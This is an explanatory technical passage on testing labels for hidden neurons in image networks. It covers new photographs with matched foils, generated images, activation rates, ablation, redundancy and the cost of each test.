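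*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes a version for farm images that runs the rank test on held-out images instead. It requires at least three images with the concept and three without. That minimum is too low to show anything by itself, because even if all three images with the concept outscore all three without it, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

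New photographs test a label best when the foils are also new and hard to distinguish from the concept. Images found using other neurons' labels, such as bidets and skyscrapers, are easy to tell apart from rugs, so an experimenter testing a rug neuron should also collect closer matches, such as tablecloths, tiled floors and rooms with bare floorboards.

### Generated images

A text-to-image generator can produce pictures for labels that are hard to photograph or search for. *CoSy* uses one to score neuron labels in three steps:

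1. Generate a set of images using the label as the prompt, for example 50 images of a coffee mug.
2. Run these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the neuron's activations.
3. Calculate the AUC of generated against control images, and the mean activation difference: the average activation for the generated images minus the average for the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

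The second score, the mean difference, is useful because the AUC reaches its maximum of 1 once all the generated images outscore all the controls, even if only barely. If they outscore the controls by a wide margin, the AUC is still 1, but the mean difference is much larger.

To check the procedure, *CoSy* applied it to output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In a ResNet-18, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and a mean difference of 6.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for random labels. Results were similar in the other three networks, so the procedure can separate correct labels from random ones, which is easier than separating "rug" from "carpeted room".

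For hidden neurons, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average AUC of 0.95 in a ResNet-50 and 0.78 in a vision transformer. *LINE* ran the benchmark with its own sample of neurons and got 0.87 and 0.74 for the same two kinds of network. Scores differ enough between runs that each one needs to be reported with its settings.

*LINE* also uses generated images to search for better labels. A language model proposes a label, an image generator makes five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose another label, and this continues for ten rounds. One neuron was first labeled "pool table", but the search found that images of "weightlifting" activated it more strongly. Trying other labels is a good test of a concept neuron, because a label can seem right just because nobody tried a better one.

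*LINE*'s benchmark scores are harder to interpret because its search chooses labels using generated images, and the labels are then tested on generated images too. Its labels for the ResNet-50 had an average AUC of 0.97 on generated images. On real photographs, the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well the photograph fitted the label was only about 0.08, compared with 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect's labels. A model similar to CLIP judged the fit, and correlations are low for rare concepts in any case. Still, a label can score almost perfectly on generated images while explaining very little of how a neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

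### The activation rate

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a stricter measure. They set a threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds for only 1% of the photographs in a large collection. The activation rate is the share of generated images for which the activation exceeds this threshold. A neuron unrelated to its label should have a rate of about 1%.

The activation rate is a stricter test than the four-way trial. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a neuron that is right in 77% of four-way trials would have an activation rate of only about 28%. A high activation rate, however, guarantees high accuracy in four-way trials with the same targets, because an image above the threshold outscores 99% of the collection and so beats three random foils about 97% of the time.

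The full method has three stages:

1. Select neurons with a clear preference. The activation exceeded by 1% of photographs must be more than ten times the median.
2. Take the 20 photographs that activate each selected neuron most, crop each to the region of highest activation, and group similar crops together. CLIP then chooses two candidate labels for each group.
3. Generate images for each label, measure the activation rate, and discard labels with a rate below the average.

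The photographs that most activated one ResNet-18 neuron suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Dogs with curly coats often have small beards, so the photographs couldn't separate the two features. The third stage separated them by testing the neuron on images generated from each label. The activation rate was 26% for "small round beards" and 98% for "curly dense coat".

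For a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.29% for their labels and 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect's, and so claim a roughly 1.5-fold improvement. The comparison is uneven because they discard their own low-scoring labels before averaging. If five labels had rates of 100%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, their average would be 60%. Discarding the two below 60% would raise the average to about 83% without improving any label.

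Without the verification stage, their average was 72.87%, so nearly half of the 28-point advantage comes from verification. The remaining 15 points may partly reflect better labels, but the first stage also leaves out neurons with no clear preference. A fair comparison would use the same neurons for both methods and either keep every label or discard the low-scoring ones from both.

Discarding bad labels is still sensible in practice, but the experimenter has to report how many were discarded, for the same reason that NeuronClassifier's accuracy has to be reported with its coverage.

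### When generated images mislead

Generated images may activate a neuron more or less strongly than photographs of the same thing. *CoSy* compared the two for output neurons in four ImageNet networks and found slightly higher activations for the generated images, with a large overlap. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman found the opposite in their scene network. They generated a counterpart for each of 793 photographs from a prompt that gave the scene type and listed the objects in the photograph. The generated images produced lower average activations in 16 of the 25 confirmed neurons, and in 21 when the generator also received the original photograph.

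The first of these counts is weak evidence, since 25 coin tosses give at least 16 heads about 11% of the time. Some of the paper's other results overstate the difference. In one comparison, Sen Sarma and colleagues selected neurons that responded very strongly to a real photograph, then found that the generated counterpart produced a lower activation in 92–96% of cases. Choosing the highest values on one side makes the other side look low even if there is no real difference. In a fairer comparison, they selected neurons whose labels matched objects in the photograph. The real image produced the higher activation in 66% of cases when the generator had only the text prompt, and in 74% when it also had the photograph.

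These studies used different networks, layers and prompts, so neither result necessarily holds for a new network. The simplest precaution is to generate images of a few concepts for which good photographs exist and compare the activations from the generated images with those from the photographs. If generated images of rugs activate every neuron weakly, a low score for the rug neuron is only weak evidence against its label.

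The generator must also be able to draw the concept. *CoSy* lists abstract labels such as "white objects" as a problem. A neuron that responds to white backgrounds could fail the test because the generated images don't reflect that part of the prompt. Subjects unlike the generator's training images cause similar trouble. Ji and colleagues got an average activation rate of 84.40% for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes and 75.45% for one trained on satellite images. With CLIP-Dissect's labels, the rates were 56.90% and 43.16%. The generated "satellite" images differed visibly from real ones in perspective and texture. But the two networks are different, and the labels chosen using CLIP may also have been worse for the satellite images, so the drop can't be attributed to the generator alone.

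A more serious problem for the image-choice test is that image generators also draw the things that usually accompany a concept. A prompt for a rug may well produce a living room with floorboards, a sofa and a rug. A neuron that responds to floorboards but is labelled "rug" would then pass the test on hundreds of new images. Generators learn from captioned pictures, as CLIP does, so they may repeat the association that produced the wrong label.

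Sometimes the generated images expose a wrong label instead. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Most generated cats would presumably be outside a carton, so the neuron would not respond to them. A wrong label is more likely to pass the test if the generator strongly links the two things, and the strength of that link is hard to know in advance.

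Editing an image gives more control than generating a whole scene. *LINE* describes using an image-to-image generator to remove the labelled concept from a picture and measuring how much the neuron's activation drops. For a rug neuron, the experimenter could remove the rug from one copy of a room photograph and the sofa from another. Removing the rug should lower the activation much more than removing the sofa. The sofa edit also shows how much editing itself changes the activation.

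### Switching the neuron off

Even if a neuron passes the test on many images, the results only show what activates it. The neuron could detect rugs perfectly without affecting any output if the later layers give its activation a weight of zero.

Ablating the neuron, which means fixing its activation at a value such as zero, can show whether the network uses it. For an image classifier, the usual measure is the drop in accuracy for each class.

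Ji and colleagues ablated a ResNet-50 neuron that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mostly for cats and their relatives. This shows that the network uses the neuron to recognise felines, which image-choice trials could not have shown. But ablating a neuron for cats' faces or whiskers could cause the same pattern, so the result doesn't prove that "cat eyes" is the right label. To separate these possibilities, the experimenter would need photographs of cats with their eyes covered.

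The effect of ablation is easy to calculate in the last hidden layer of such a network, where Ji and colleagues did most of their analysis. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so setting a neuron to zero subtracts its activation times its weight for that class. Suppose a photograph of a tabby cat scores 12.0 for "tabby" and 11.0 for "fox". The neuron's activation is 2, and its weights for the two classes are 0.8 and 0.1. Ablating the neuron lowers "tabby" by 1.6 and "fox" by 0.2. The scores are now 10.4 and 10.8, so the network predicts "fox" instead of "tabby".

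If the original score for "tabby" had been 14.0, the answer wouldn't have changed, even though the neuron would have contributed just as much. The change in scores is therefore worth reporting along with the change in accuracy.

The pattern across classes can also reveal a wrong label. If ablating a "pen" neuron lowers accuracy equally for pens, knives and hairbrushes, the network probably uses it to detect long, thin things. If ablating a neuron lowers accuracy equally for every class, the neuron may just be important to the network as a whole. The experimenter should compare the drop for the named class with the drops for the other classes, then repeat the comparison for other neurons with similar average activations.

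Zero isn't always a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is normally about 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they have rarely or never received, and any resulting errors may have little to do with rugs. If a neuron signals rugs by a low activation, setting it to zero could move the output toward "rug" on every photograph. Setting the activation to its average over many photographs avoids both problems. The experimenter can also raise the activation on photographs without rugs, as Radford and colleagues did with their sentiment unit, and see whether the output moves toward "rug".

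### Redundant neurons

Switching off a neuron may have no measurable effect, even if the neuron passes every test of selectivity. One reason is that other neurons carry the same information.

Suppose a second neuron has the same activation and weights as the cat-eye neuron, and "tabby" leads "fox" by 2.5 points. Switching off either neuron reduces the lead by 1.4, to 1.1, so the network still answers "tabby". Switching off both puts "fox" ahead by 0.3. An experimenter who switches off one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters to the answer.

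Ji and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks contain redundant neurons. They also point out that ablation studies such as Morcos and colleagues' measure how important a neuron is to the network's performance, without testing whether a description of the neuron is correct. A neuron that is selective for rugs may be unimportant if other neurons do the same job, while a neuron that responds to edges everywhere may be essential without being selective for any object.

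Ablating groups of neurons can detect redundancy, but testing every group is impractical, since a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs alone. Labels can narrow the search because neurons that share a label are the most likely to be redundant. In the first SUN2012 network, for example, a researcher could ablate all six "snowy mountain" neurons together and check whether accuracy for snowy mountains falls more than it does after ablating six other neurons with similar activations. If it does, the network uses the group, although this doesn't show that it needs every neuron in it.

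Even ablation can miss a concept that the network spreads over many weakly selective neurons. If ablating a neuron has no effect, the safest conclusion is that the network can do the task without that neuron.

### Networks with no output for the concept

Ablation needs an output to measure. A network that classifies scenes or animals has an output for each class, but CVCL's vision encoder produces only an embedding. Its language encoder has no embedding for "rug", so CVCL has no "rug" output that ablation could change.

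For words in the child's transcripts, the experimenter can measure the effect of ablation on CVCL's ordinary word matching. For example, they can ablate the "ball" neuron and check whether CVCL gets fewer "ball" trials right while its accuracy on other words stays about the same. The drop may be hard to detect for words that CVCL already matches poorly.

For an unheard word such as "rug", the experimenter has to choose some other outcome:

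- **The embedding.** Ablating almost any neuron that feeds into the embedding will change it. The question is whether photographs of rugs become harder to separate from other photographs, and whether this affects rugs more than other objects.
- **A linear probe.** A probe fitted before the ablation shows whether that probe relied on the neuron. Fitting a new probe afterwards shows whether the other neurons still hold the information. Neither result shows that the network itself uses the neuron, because the probe isn't part of the network.
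- **The training task.** The encoder learned from the child's video by some self-supervised task. If ablating the neuron makes the network worse at that task on frames with rugs in particular, the network does use the neuron for something related to rugs. This requires access to the training video, or to similar footage.

Testing the neuron's effect on the training task comes closest to testing "use" in the usual sense. Without such an experiment, the claim about a word absent from training should be limited to whether the neuron responds selectively to the concept or whether the concept can be read out from it.

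### Order and cost

New photographs should normally come first, because a failure on them is the easiest to interpret. Generated images come second, to test rival labels and edits that would be difficult to photograph. Ablation comes last, because it is hard to tell what the network uses a neuron for while the neuron's label is still in doubt.

The costs below assume 80 concepts, 50 images for each, and a test collection the size of Ke and colleagues'. They are rough estimates.

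| Test | Main cost | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs with matched foils | Finding 4,000 target photographs and checking them by hand, about 5.5 hours at five seconds each, plus the foils | The neuron prefers the foils |
| Generated images | 4,000 images, or 120,000 generator steps at 30 steps per image | A rival label does clearly better, and photographs agree |
| Ablating one neuron in the last hidden layer | Almost nothing, because stored activations and weights are enough | None; no effect may mean redundancy |
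| Ablating one neuron in an earlier layer | Running the later layers about 272,000 times (80 neurons × 3,406 photographs) | None, for the same reason |
| Ablating groups | As for one neuron, multiplied by the number of groups and control groups | The effect is no larger than for the control groups |

Checking photographs by hand takes too long when there are thousands of labels, so it makes sense to screen the labels with generated images first. A full search for better labels requires more images. *LINE* starts with ten labels, tries ten more and adds a summary label, using about 105 images per neuron. That is 8,400 images for 80 concept neurons, but about 400,000 for all 3,840 neurons in a ResNeXt-50. Screening will reject some good labels because the generator draws them badly, so a random sample of the rejected labels should go on to the test with photographs.
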